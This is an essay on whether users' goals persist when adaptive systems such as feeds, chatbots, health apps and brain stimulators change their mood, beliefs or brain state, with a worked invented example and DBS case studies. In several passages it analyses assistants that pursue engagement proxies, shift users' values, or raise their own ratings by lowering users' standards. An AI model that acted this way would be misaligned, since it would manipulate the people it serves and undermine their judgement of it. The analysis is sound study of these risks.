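# When an AI system changes its user: whether the user's goals persist, and how to check that the assistant still serves them

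## How an AI system can change the person it serves

Adaptive AI systems adjust what they do according to how a person responds. Examples include a video feed that picks the next clip based on what someone has watched, a chatbot that remembers past conversations, a health app that learns when to send a reminder, and a brain implant that raises and lowers its current as brain activity changes. Over months of use, these systems can alter a person's mood, attention, habits, beliefs or brain activity, and those changes may lead the person to want different things.

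This makes it hard to tell whether the system serves its user, because a user who is asked will judge it by standards that the system may have changed. AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue what people want, has mostly treated those wants as fixed. *Long-term Measurements* (2026), a paper on studying human–AI interaction over long periods, points out that the usual ways of training and testing language models make this assumption. Yet people's higher-level goals can change a good deal over months, through age, personality and circumstances, even without the AI's influence.

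### The loop

A person's *state* is whatever in their mind and body affects how they judge and choose at a given time, such as mood, arousal, beliefs, habits, and brain activity. An adaptive system repeatedly measures or infers this state, acts on the person, and uses their response to choose its next action.

*ComBodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in detail. It proposes a class of assistant built around a person's condition, whereas most software deals with files and most robots with objects. Its opening example is an older adult who misses a dose of medicine. A program can send another reminder, but the person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided against the drug, and a second reminder clearly suits only the first case. So the system must estimate the person's state, which it cannot observe, from fragments such as messages,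 sensor readings and a record of what happened last time. It then chooses an action, such as informing, reminding, recommending, coaching, nudging, calling in a human expert or doing nothing.

After that the person's state moves on. In a simplified version of the paper's notation:

*H*ₜ₊₁ ∼ *T*(*H*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *e*ₜ)

Here *H*ₜ is the person's current state, *a*ₜ the system's action, *u*ₜ the person's own actions and *e*ₜ outside events. *T* is a probability distribution, so the same action can leave the same person in different states. The system then takes a new reading, records whether the person accepted or ignored the help and whether it was useful, and updates its memory for the next round.

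Only one of the formula's four inputs is the system's action, so a person who changes while using an assistant may not have changed because of it.

At present, no one can measure *H* very well. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of research on such systems, describes live estimates of a person's state, competence and reliance on the AI as "proxied at best". A *proxy* is something measured in place of the thing of interest, such as time spent watching in place of enjoyment.

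An *adaptive intervention* is a series of actions on a person, each chosen based on how the person responded to earlier ones. A human can deliver one, as a good physiotherapist does. A *closed-loop system* measures, acts, measures again and adjusts without waiting for a human decision.

### Four channels

In 2026, recommendation and conversation reach people through mass consumer products. Adaptive health prompts are used for narrow tasks, while more ambitious versions are mostly proposals and trials. Closed-loop brain stimulation is an approved treatment for patients who have implants and are under a clinic's care.

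Of the four, recommendation has been used at scale the longest. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* describes a typical case, the stream of short videos on Instagram. The system gathers candidate videos, uses a lightweight model to narrow them to about 100, and then predicts how the user would respond to each. It predicts, for example, whether the user would swipe away within three seconds, watch more of the video than 95% of the people who saw videos of that length, comment, reshare, or follow the author. The system combines these predictions into a score that it uses to order the videos, and it uses the user's responses to make later predictions.

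There is good evidence that a feed of this kind can change people's political opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of the platform X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 finished the study. Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events slightly in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it produced no comparable shift back. This seems to be partly because the algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

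However, an opinion about a criminal investigation is not a goal, and party allegiance did not change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer than several weeks to shift. X has also since replaced the system. According to PPC Land, the code it published in January 2026 still ranks posts by predicted engagement but uses a newer kind of model. The experiment therefore supports the limited claim that a feed can change part of a person's state and that the change may persist after the feed is removed.

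In conversation, an AI system acts through words and learns about the person mostly through words. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, for example, told users that new conversations build on what the chatbot already knows about them. By May 2026, the default model was drawing on past chats, uploaded files and, for users who connect it, Gmail, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Android Authority's *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you* (2026) reported that a new memory system followed in June, first for paying users in the United States, and that free users were due to get it within weeks. Users can correct or delete what it stores.

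OpenAI judges this memory by whether it carries useful context forward, respects stated preferences (a vegetarian should not have to repeat the fact) and stays current as time passes. These are sensible tests of whether the record of the user is accurate, but they don't check how the conversations affect the user. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real-world chatbot use, comes closer to that second question. One pattern it screens for is chatbots telling users what they ought to value or prioritise when they could have helped them clarify their own values.

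Health prompts come closer to an explicit attempt to change someone. The standard form is the just-in-time adaptive intervention, a program that uses context and recent behaviour to decide when to send a prompt and what it should say. For example, a medication reminder might move to the morning because the evening ones go unanswered. *A Framework for Longitudinal Health AI Agents* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that systems of this kind work for discrete tasks such as taking medicine, keeping appointments and filling in a daily log. Some use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a higher reward. But the designers often assume that the person's goals, or the reward, stay fixed. The program adjusts the timing and wording of its prompts but rarely updates the goals it was designed around.

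Such prompts may not stay effective. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (2026) followed people for a month as they exercised with the help of AI-made videos of themselves. They continued to outperform the control group, but the extra gain from the videos levelled off. The study tested personalised prompts more than adaptive ones, so it is only a rough guide.

The last channel is direct stimulation of the brain. In deep brain stimulation, surgically implanted electrodes deliver electrical pulses to a chosen region. Conventional stimulation uses fixed settings, while adaptive stimulation responds to a signal from the patient's brain. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, explains how adaptive stimulation usually works for Parkinson's disease. The implant tracks the strength of rhythms of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure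 involved in movement, and adjusts the stimulation as that strength changes.

The current example is Medtronic's device, which American regulators have approved. Fierce Biotech's *FDA approves Medtronic's adaptive deep-brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease* describes the upgrade as essentially a software update to implants already in place. The company said more than 40,000 patients worldwide may be eligible. Medtronic (2026) announced a Canadian licence in May.

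Sources disagree about how much AI these implants use. The essay calls reinforcement learning, together with a related search method, the dominant approach. *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* (Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of the field and probably the better guide. It found that real-time use of the more advanced control methods in humans "remains rare", and it describes adaptive systems for the nervous system as still in their infancy. Present-day implants, then, are closed-loop systems but usually learn little. Most of what doctors know about stimulation and patients' goals comes from the older devices, which a doctor sets and no AI adjusts.

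This loop also occurs outside clinics. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) point to two consumer sleep headbands, the FRENZ Brainband and the Elemind, that read electrical activity through the scalp and respond with sound. Consumer sensors of this type give only rough estimates of mental states, but wearers cannot easily see how a device interprets their signals. They are therefore less able to check the device than a ChatGPT user who can inspect a list of stored memories.

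### Goals and objectives

A *goal* is an outcome that a person aims at over time. It differs from a passing want, such as watching one more episode tonight, and from a means to an end, such as a gym membership. A person's *earlier goals* are the goals they hold before an AI system changes their state, and their *later goals* are the goals they hold afterward.

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) defines goals as mental representations of desired future states and notes that people cannot always state them. It cites a study in which people asked to list their objectives often left out ones they later recognised as important. A goal that is missing from a user's list in January but appears in June may therefore be an old one that the user had not yet put into words. Goals also come in layers, with small tasks serving larger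 aims, and progress on one goal can get in the way of another. People revise their goals as they pursue them. Molinaro and colleagues say that working with generative AI may itself shape the goals people form, and they want long-term studies of how this happens.

The *assistant's objective* is what the AI system actually pursues, or what its makers actually optimise it for. This may differ from its instructions and from what it tells the user. Instagram's feed shows that such a difference can arise without anyone lying. Meta writes that it wants people to see content they enjoy and find interesting, but the predictions it lists are mostly about watching, commenting, resharing and following. One prediction, whether the user would click "Interested" if given the option, is closer to the user's own judgement, but it concerns a single video and not how to spend an evening.

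### Two questions that depend on each other

When an AI system changes its user, we can ask whether the user's earlier goals still hold and whether the assistant's objective matches the goals that count. The first question is about the person and the second is mainly about the machine, and they can have different answers. A user may keep every goal they started with while their assistant works to increase the time they spend with it. Or an assistant may keep pushing a user towards a marathon that the user has sensibly given up after a knee injury. "The goals that count" is a placeholder for now, because people disagree about whether the earlier or the later goals should have authority.

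In practice, it is hard to separate the question of whether a user's goals persist from the question of whether the assistant still serves them. The usual evidence that an assistant serves its user is the user's approval, such as a rating, a renewed subscription, or a statement that it helps. But a rating depends on both what has happened to the user and the standards the user applies. Because an assistant can change the user who rates it, it can raise its rating by lowering the user's standards as well as by improving the user's life.

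*SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for aligning AI agents with their users, gives the example of a user who lets an agent charge a personal card once because a company payment account is down. The agent proposes the same card next time, and the user accepts because it is convenient. The workaround soon becomes routine, and the user is lending money to an employer and filing for reimbursement, having consented to every step. *SPEAR* concludes that a user and a system do not necessarily become better aligned when the user adapts to the system. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) uses the term "neuroadaptive overfitting" for a related failure in devices that read the brain, in which adaptation improves a short-term proxy, such as reduced effort, but damages something the user cares about more.

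When a user has dropped a goal and is content, how far to trust that contentment depends partly on what the assistant was rewarded for. If it was rewarded when the user wanted less, the user's new goals need closer scrutiny than they would without that reward. Going back to the earlier goals is not always the right remedy, because the user may have learned that those goals were mistaken.

### An invented example: Mara

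In this invented example, Mara uses an adaptive wellbeing assistant that tracks her days, sends her prompts and talks with her in the evenings. She sets three goals at the start.

| Mara's goal at the start | Six months later |
|---|---|
| Sleep seven hours a night | She sleeps well |
| Finish a qualification | She has dropped it |
| See friends twice a week | She sees them once a fortnight |

She also rates her social life out of 10. The rating was 5 at the start and is now 6.

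The sleep goal looks like a clear success. The qualification is harder to interpret. Mara may have found that the course was wrong for her. Or late study may have been cutting into her sleep, and the assistant, which had a sleep figure to improve, may have kept suggesting an early night. She aimed to see friends four times a fortnight and sees them once, yet she rates her social life higher than before. The meetings may be better, or her friends may have moved away and she may have accepted it. Six months of evening conversations with an assistant may also have led her to expect less from people.

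Mara can say which of these sounds right to her, and her answer is evidence, though it comes from Mara as she is now. It would also help to know the assistant's objective and what she would have done without the assistant, but both are deliberately left out of the example.

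## What it means for a goal to stay the same

Whether a goal has stayed the same depends on which of its features we compare. Mara's list has changed after six months, but comparing the lists is not a reliable way to tell whether her goals have changed. She could still want what a deleted item was meant to achieve, and her goals could have changed even if she had kept the wording exactly as it was.

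### Five respects

A goal has a wording, a set of outcomes that would satisfy it, a weight relative to the person's other goals, and a role as a means to something else or as an end in itself. The person may also *endorse* it, meaning that on reflection they approve of having it. Any one of these five can change while the others stay the same.

A goal's wording is the easiest thing to record, but it is probably the weakest evidence of whether the goal has stayed the same. In *Reduced Specificity of Personal Goals and Explanations for Goal Attainment*, Dickson and Moberly (2013) asked clinically depressed people and a comparison group to write down goals that mattered to them. The depressed participants listed about as many goals, but less specific ones. Someone who wrote "run ten kilometres in May" last year and "get fitter" this year could still have the May race in mind.

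The words can also stay put while the satisfying outcomes change. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. On this definition, the goal of seeing friends four times a fortnight picks out every fortnight with four or more meetings. If the person decides that one meeting is enough, the new set contains all of the old one and a good deal more, though they may still call the goal "seeing friends". (Their ratings of their social life may then mean something different too, which researchers call response shift.)

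Taken literally, the definition seems too strict, because it counts every adjustment as a new goal and people adjust their goals all the time. *How much do people revise their goals* (Theobald et al., 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that people raise their goals after success and lower them after failure. The further performance was from the goal, the larger the revision (a correlation of 0.51). This seems to happen largely because success and failure change people's self-efficacy, their belief that they can do the task. An assistant that made its user less confident might therefore lower the user's goals without mentioning them.

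The weight a person gives to each goal can change with age. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems shape preferences, cites research in which older adults give increasing priority to close relationships and emotional balance. So someone could hold the same two goals at 30 and 60 but resolve conflicts between them in opposite ways.

Expecting less success with a goal is easily mistaken for caring about it less. *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* (Dickson, Moberly and colleagues, 2016) compared 42 depressed people with 51 who had never been depressed. The two groups rated their goals as about equally important, but the depressed group rated their desired outcomes as less likely, averaging 6.2 on a scale from 1 to 9, compared with 7.3 for the others. A person may therefore put less effort into a goal without caring about it less. The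 study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that depression lowered anyone's expectations.

Kanwal and Tran summarise research showing that people often keep a goal while changing the means they use to pursue it. But the same activity can be a means for one person and an end for another. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants talked with an AI daily for 28 days. Among those assigned to personal conversations, the share who named AI as a preferred partner for personal matters rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, while the share who named humans fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among those free to talk about anything, the share who named AI also rose, from 24.9% to 34.4%, while preferences hardly changed among those assigned to non-personal topics. These percentages don't show whether the participants' goals changed. If the people who shifted towards AI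 talk about their troubles to feel better, they have found another means to the same goal, but if they also wanted to be known by a friend, they have lost part of the goal itself.

A person can stop endorsing a goal but keep pursuing it. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, which pools 235 studies of how people adjust goals when they face difficulty, distinguishes effort from attachment. Some people let go of a goal mentally but keep working at it, while others stop working but stay attached. The theorists it draws on expect both to harm wellbeing. A lawyer might work towards a partnership for years after deciding it isn't worth wanting, and the lawyer's work diary wouldn't show the change.

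It is not necessarily good for a goal to persist. Chin and colleagues count the ability to reset goals as part of being in control of one's life, and the inability to change them as one way of losing control. An assistant may have served its user badly if the user wants exactly the same things after ten years.

### Which layers a change of state moves

Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into four layers. Short-term wants are urges for comfort, pleasure or relief. Instrumental goals concern actions that lead to some outcome. Identity covers longer-term commitments and standards, including views about which of one's motives should take priority. Values are abstract priorities such as security, achievement and benevolence. A student may at the same time want to go to bed, aim to pass an exam, think of herself as someone who finishes what she starts, and value achievement.

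There is some evidence that the layers differ in stability, with wants changing most easily and values least. The research that Kanwal and Tran cite links hunger and arousal mainly to impatience and risk, while values shift largely as one generation replaces another. But the evidence about values comes mostly from comparing whole populations, so it cannot show how well one person's values would hold up against years of personalised influence. Some changes in a person's state also affect the upper layers, as the antidepressant example below shows.

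A change of state can also alter behaviour without altering any layer, by changing which one wins. Kanwal and Tran propose measuring how far the layers recommend different actions and limiting the total disagreement over time:

Σ γᵗ *D*(θₜ, *s*ₜ) ≤ ε

*D* is the disagreement at time *t*, given the person's preferences θₜ and situation *s*ₜ. The factor γ can give less weight to conflict further in the future, and ε is the most conflict that the system may cause. One example is someone who works longer hours to support a family and so sees less of it. The remedy is to revise the instrumental goal of working longer hours so that it serves the commitment to the family again.

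However, a system could satisfy the inequality by weakening the commitment. If the student stops caring about exams, her layers agree and she goes to bed. Agreement between layers is therefore weak evidence on its own that a person's goals have survived. Kanwal and Tran add other limits, including limits on manipulation, partly for this kind of reason.

### The same goals in a different state

State-dependent valuation means that people value the same outcome differently depending on their state at the time. Hunger is the plainest case. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, tested 50 people twice, once after eating and once after a ten-hour fast, on choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They modelled the present value of a reward as

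*V* = *R* / (1 + *kD*)

where *R* is its size, *D* the delay in days and *k* the person's discount rate. A higher *k* means more impatience, and a reward loses half its value after 1/*k* days. For chocolate bars, hunger cut this half-life from 35 days to 3. For money it fell from about 90 days to 40, and for song downloads from about 40 to 12. On the logarithmic scale that the researchers used, the effect on money and music averaged a quarter of the effect on food.

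March, Ting and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific effects of hunger on attention and choice*, expected a similar spillover but did not find one. They tested 70 people both hungry and sated. Some of the choices led to real rewards, whereas Skrynka and Vincent's rewards were imaginary. Hungry participants chose tasty food over healthy food more often, though the result only just reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). They were not reliably less patient about book vouchers or less generous to a charity. Eye tracking showed that hunger drew people's gaze to the tasty options but not to the impatient or selfish ones. A study of this size could miss a small spillover, but both experiments found that hunger acts mainly on the value of food, and neither suggests that it changes what people want from life.

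Research on sexual arousal shows a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. *The Effect of Sexual Arousal on Sexual Decision Making* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) asked men how likely they were to do various unusual, risky or coercive things. On a 100-point scale, the relevant answers averaged 36 for unaroused men and 53 for aroused men. But the men apparently took the laptops home, and the aroused group had a far more demanding task. *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal* (Imhoff and Schmidt) moved the experiment to a laboratory, used recorded stories and included women. Arousal raised scores on the sexual questions but not on questions about other kinds of misbehaviour. One result was no longer significant when the researchers added back participants whose reported arousal did not match their group. *Love on the Brain*, a thesis with 91 participants, found a smaller effect than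 the original study. All three studies measured what people predicted or intended, which may not match what they would do.

The passage of time can reverse a choice too. A well-known example from the psychologist George Ainslie appears in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026). Most adults say they would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost no one prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. Yet if they wait four years, the distant choice becomes the near one. The usual model discounts each year of delay by a factor δ and then multiplies everything later than now by a further factor β:

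value = *u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + δ³*u*₃ + …)

Here *u*₀ is what the person gets now, *u*₁ what they get in a year, and so on. A β below 1 is called *present bias*. Suppose $100 is worth twice as much to someone as $50. They will wait in the distant choice if δ² is above 0.5, and take the $50 now if βδ² is below 0.5. Both conditions can hold for the same β and δ, so the reversal does not require a change of goals.

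Present bias must be fairly strong to produce Ainslie's reversal. *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. With the estimate for money, the reversal happens only if δ² is between 0.5 and about 0.53, while with the other estimate the range extends to 0.67. Present bias is therefore likely to matter more for food, comfort and effort than for cash. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* also gives a rival model in which a person's patience varies over time, and this model produces the same reversal. So an impatient choice may come from a steady bias or from a temporary state.

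### Suppressed or gone

A goal is *suppressed* if the person would take it up again without a new reason once their state returned to what it was. Otherwise, it is gone. The obvious test is to remove whatever changed their state and wait to see whether they take the goal up again.

For example, semaglutide and similar appetite drugs imitate a gut hormone called GLP-1, and many patients find that the drugs quieten "food noise", the persistent and often unwelcome thoughts about food. According to *Food noise as a missing piece in obesity treatment*, these thoughts reliably come back within days to weeks of stopping the drug, so the drug suppressed them rather than removing them.

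Other changes outlast the event that caused them. *Identifying Time Preference Shocks* (2026) uses Italian household surveys from before and after a 2009 earthquake. People interviewed within weeks of the earthquake reported markedly less patience than people interviewed earlier that year, and the difference remained in 2011 and 2013. Those who answered again in 2020 still reported low patience on average, but there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Their surroundings had also changed, so the surveys cannot show that they would have stayed impatient wherever they lived.

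The waiting test can mislead because a few weeks may be too short for a goal that recovers slowly. It can also mislead if the chance to pursue the goal passes during the wait, because the goal may then come back only as a regret.

### How goals end

A goal can disappear from someone's list because they achieved it, they learned of a reason not to pursue it, another goal took its place, or they lost some of their capacity to care.

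The simplest way for a goal to end is for the person to achieve it, as when they complete a qualification. But some goals continue after they are met. Someone who wants to sleep seven hours a night can manage it this month and still have to do it again the next.

Learning is harder to identify. In *Patients' and clinicians' perspectives on relevant treatment outcomes in depression*, a third of patients said that their goals had changed after several episodes of depression, when they realised that full recovery was not attainable. If they were right, they revised their goals for a good reason. But Dickson and colleagues found that depressed people tend to expect less success. A belief formed in a low mood may feel exactly like a discovery. To tell whether someone gave up a goal because they learned something, we have to ask whether their new belief was true and whether they had good grounds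 for it.

People who run into obstacles may choose a new means to the same higher goal, scale the goal back, or form a new higher goal. Only the last fully replaces the original goal. *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* cites earlier work in which wellbeing correlated more strongly with taking up new goals (0.19) than with letting go of old ones (0.08). In Dickson and colleagues' study, depressed participants reported letting go of unattainable goals more readily than the comparison group did, and finding it harder to take up new ones. Abandoning a goal is therefore more worrying when no new goal replaces it, although most of this research measured people only once and cannot establish causation.

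The best evidence on emotional dulling comes from research on antidepressants. De las Cuevas (2026), in *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, reviews research on patients who feel both good and bad emotions less strongly. Estimates of how many patients on these drugs report this vary widely between studies, typically from about 40% to over 60%. *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part IV* describes some of these patients as indifferent to events and people that should matter to them. De las Cuevas distinguishes blunting from *anhedonia*, a reduced capacity for pleasure, and from *apathy*, a loss of initiative that often causes the person little distress. Doctors cannot always separate the drug's effect from remaining symptoms of depression, but blunting may ease when they lower the dose. If it does, the patient's concerns were suppressed rather than lost.

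Dulling also tends to spread to other goals. Someone whose emotions have flattened may care less about most things, whereas someone who has learned that a course was wrong for them still cares about other things as much as before. So when a person drops a goal, it helps to check whether they still care as much about their other goals.

### Three hard cases

In the randomised trial *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, semaglutide reduced weekly craving and the number of drinks on drinking days, but there was no evidence that it changed how many days people drank. For a patient who wanted to cut down, the craving was a short-term want that worked against that goal, so losing it leaves the goal intact and easier to reach.

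Food is more complicated, because people can value eating for its own sake as well as be tempted by it. Patients in *Changes in Eating Behaviour During Treatment With Obesity Medications* mostly described relief, but one said, "I'm not looking forward to a meal because I'm not thinking about it." If that person had cared about long dinners with friends, the drug may have weakened something they valued as well as something that troubled them. Du, Yang and Chen (2026) argue in *Altered eating experience during GLP-1 receptor agonist therapy* that patients' sense of taste mostly still works, but that they find food less rewarding than before.

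Researchers have not settled why weight-loss drugs affect alcohol use. *When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* lists changes in the brain's reward system, weight loss and aversion caused by the treatment as possible explanations. The mechanism matters because a drinker put off by nausea may want the drink as much as ever. Measurement is also at an early stage. Ortiz-Martínez (2026), in *Food Noise in Obesity*, found two questionnaires designed to measure food noise, but not enough evidence that either detects the effects of treatment.

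A child takes up the piano to please a parent and at 16 plays for the sake of playing. What began as a means has become an end. The outcomes that would satisfy the player have changed too, because the teenager can hear differences that the child could not. Kanwal and Tran draw on a long tradition, from the philosopher John Dewey onwards, in which people find out what they want by acting. On that view, the child is poorly placed to judge the teenager's goal because the child has not yet experienced what the teenager is aiming for.

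But practice can also produce attachment for worse reasons. Kanwal and Tran cite good evidence that past investment makes people persist in failing projects. One way to tell whether the pianist's attachment comes from past investment is to ask whether she would still want to play if the ten years of lessons had cost nothing. Kanwal and Tran also report that choosing something changes people's preferences most often when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If so, an assistant that steers first choices has the most effect on users who don't yet know what they like.

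Suppose someone who has worked 70 hours a week for years gets effective treatment for anxiety and stops wanting a promotion. The ambition may have been a way to keep the anxiety down, in which case the treatment serves the same end better and they no longer need the ambition. They may always have doubted that the job was worth it and can now act on that doubt, or the treatment may have dulled them.

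The closest evidence, De las Cuevas's review, is mixed. Some patients, especially those with a history of severe anxiety, experience blunting as protective, while others feel "less like oneself". The same patient may welcome blunting during a crisis and resent it a year later. To judge the case of the lost ambition, we would want to know whether other interests faded too and whether the ambition came back on a lower dose. If it came back along with the anxiety, that would be consistent both with dulling and with the ambition having been a means, so even the waiting test would not settle the question.

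### Mara's three goals

Mara's sleep goal has kept the same wording and standard, and she is meeting it. But she may have wanted sleep so that she could study in the evenings. If so, the goal's role changed when she stopped studying, and the assistant has helped her meet a goal that no longer serves its original purpose.

A user has left a course and no longer wants the qualification. If she took the course to get a better job and has found another way to get one, her higher goal survives. She may instead have learned that the course would not get her what she wanted, or found something she prefers. If she has also lost interest in most other things, it is more likely that her motivation has dulled in general. If she would enrol again after a month without the assistant, the goal was only suppressed.

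Suppose Mara still lists "see friends" as a goal but now thinks once a fortnight is plenty. She has lowered her standard for meeting the goal without changing how she words it. If her evening conversations with the assistant now provide some of what her friends used to, she has also either replaced one means with another or lost part of an end, depending on why she wanted friends.

The question of whether her goals stayed the same therefore has several true answers. One of the three survived if we judge by her January wording and standards, two if we judge by the names she gives them, and possibly all three if we judge by what she values most deeply, since she may still care about health, competence and friendship as much as ever. The useful answer depends on why someone is asking. A programmer deciding what prompts to send needs to know her current standards. Someone worried that the assistant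 has changed who she is should look at her commitments and whether she endorses them.

### Feeling that a change is one's own

Mara may feel that the changes are authentically hers, but people can feel this about changes that something else caused. Molinaro and colleagues, for instance, cite research in which AI systems shaped what users required of a task in ways the users did not always recognise.

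Noticing the influence may not help much either. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI advice, participants whose assistant used their personal context felt more influenced than the others did, but they did not endorse its recommendation more strongly or think worse of the assistant. The researchers note that a worse rating could have indicated that participants recognised the influence and objected to it. Similarly, Ariely and Loewenstein argue that people can correct for arousal only if they appreciate how it is affecting them.

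Many patients notice when a treatment has changed them, and some dislike the change. Patients who feel "less like oneself" on antidepressants are using introspection successfully, at least up to a point. But their sense of what is authentic can shift between phases of treatment while their emotional blunting stays the same, so it does not track the blunting very closely.

A change that other people induced can also be a person's own in every sense that matters. The pianist's parent and teacher induced a love of music, and few people would call that love foreign to the pianist. Whether a goal belongs to a person is a separate question from where it came from, and a feeling of ownership is mostly evidence that the goal belongs to them.

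A system that changes its user may also change the standards the user judges by, which is a problem for tests based on endorsement, as it is for satisfaction ratings. Kanwal and Tran's version asks whether the person, judging from their final preferences, would rather things had gone differently. Whether those preferences should have that authority is a separate question. A feeling that something is wrong deserves more weight than a feeling that all is well, because a change in a person's standards can remove the grounds for complaint, and apathy often comes with little distress.

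Introspection is also more reliable about some aspects of a goal than others. Mara is the best source on whether she now approves of seeing friends once a fortnight. She is less reliable on whether she would have approved in January, and a note written then would be better evidence. She is even less reliable on what she would want after a month without the assistant.

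## What brain stimulation patients show about goals before and after treatment

Mara cannot easily find out what she would want without her assistant, because the effects of six months of conversation would remain after she deleted the app. The question is easier to answer for someone with a brain stimulator. A doctor can turn the device down, which sometimes changes the patient's mood within minutes, and ask the patient the same question before and after. Researchers have also questioned patients before surgery and again up to a year later.

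### Constant and adaptive stimulation

In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a battery-powered stimulator in the chest sends pulses to electrodes implanted in the brain. Doctors mostly use it for Parkinson's disease, which causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, when medication no longer gives enough relief. They also use it for a few severe psychiatric disorders. Glannon points out in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* that doctors can adjust or reverse DBS, whereas older operations that destroy brain tissue can do permanent damage.

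With constant stimulation, a clinician chooses which contacts on each electrode to use and sets the strength, length and frequency of the pulses. Patients can usually switch the stimulator on and off but cannot change the settings.

In the first human trials of adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's disease, the device stimulated when a brain rhythm linked to the symptoms rose above a fixed threshold, which cut short the longest bursts of that rhythm. In *Proceedings of the Seventh Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, Ramirez-Zamora, Giordano and colleagues (2020) reported that adaptive stimulation did at least as well as constant stimulation in all eight Parkinson's trials they counted. But most of this testing was short and took place in clinics.

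The patients in the studies below received constant stimulation set by clinicians, although some patients can now get adaptive stimulation from an approved device. These studies show what can happen to people when a machine changes their state, but not what happens when an algorithm decides how to change it.

### A mood that followed the settings

Coutinho, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a 73-year-old man with Parkinson's disease and no psychiatric history. Following surgery, he had three short episodes of impulsive behaviour, each after clinicians activated the same contact on his left electrode. Before one of these adjustments he was calm and said little. Fifteen minutes later he was agitated and talkative, and he kicked and walked backwards during a walking test. He could not stop laughing but denied feeling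 euphoric. A lower setting helped in the clinic, but he was still impulsive at home and grabbed a waitress in a restaurant.

After another doctor had corrected the settings, he came back so that the team could repeat the change on video. On a mood questionnaire where a higher score means a worse mood, he scored 51 on his usual settings. Soon after the team activated the contact, he scored −4, felt ecstatic and grabbed an examiner by the leg. When they restored the usual settings, he became fairly calm again and scored 46.

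By his own ratings, the settings that made him grab people were much better than his usual ones, so a device that adjusted itself to improve his mood score would have moved towards those settings.

His goals seem to have survived the episodes, at least in part. He said he had been doing things he both wanted and did not want to do, which suggests that short-term wants were overriding standards he still held. This is only one case, and he may have been unusually susceptible, since he had mild cognitive impairment and had once become hypersexual on a higher dose of medication. Coutinho and colleagues report that about 4 to 15% of Parkinson's patients have episodes of elevated mood after stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus, the most common target. *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment* estimates the rate of hypomania, a mild form of mania, at 4%. Coutinho's figure is higher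 partly because it includes episodes too mild for that diagnosis.

### The Dutch case

The best-known case in this field is more serious because doctors could not find a stimulation setting that worked. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) reports on a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after he began DBS, a hospital admitted him with mania caused by the stimulation. He was behaving chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and he was not mentally competent to decide about his treatment.

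When his doctors adjusted the stimulator, his insight and judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms returned so severely that he could not leave his bed. The doctors found no setting that let him both move and think clearly. He could live in a nursing home with a sound mind and a severe disability, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well.

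The doctors asked him to choose while the stimulator was off, because they considered him competent then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward, so he was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

Competence here means the ability to understand a treatment decision and weigh the options. The mania took this ability away, but the disability did not. The man therefore had the authority to decide at one setting but not at another, and his doctors controlled the setting. The Dutch title describes his competence as *manipuleerbaar*, "manipulable".

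The man's illness also contributed to this choice. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) explain in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* that the range of workable stimulation settings shrank as the disease progressed. He faced the choice only once no workable setting remained.

Glannon asks whether despair at being unable to move distorted the man's reasoning and left him incompetent to choose. He finds no obvious sign of this and argues that mild depression would not have made the man incompetent. That seems right, but a person's state can still influence a competent choice. The man was living with the disability when he chose, whereas he could only remember or imagine the mania. Hungry people value food more than they do after a meal, and someone who cannot leave his bed may value movement more than he would on his feet.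 His doctors had good reason to ask him when they did, but he had no neutral state in which they could have asked him.

The choice resembles an advance directive, in which someone decides on their future care in case they later can't. But Glannon notes that the man lost his competence as soon as the stimulation resumed, rather than gradually as in dementia, and that his doctors could restore it by switching the stimulator off. Glannon concludes that they should have offered to switch it off later and ask him again, unless he had competently refused such a review in advance. A further question is whether the man's judgement with the stimulator off should outrank his judgement with it on.

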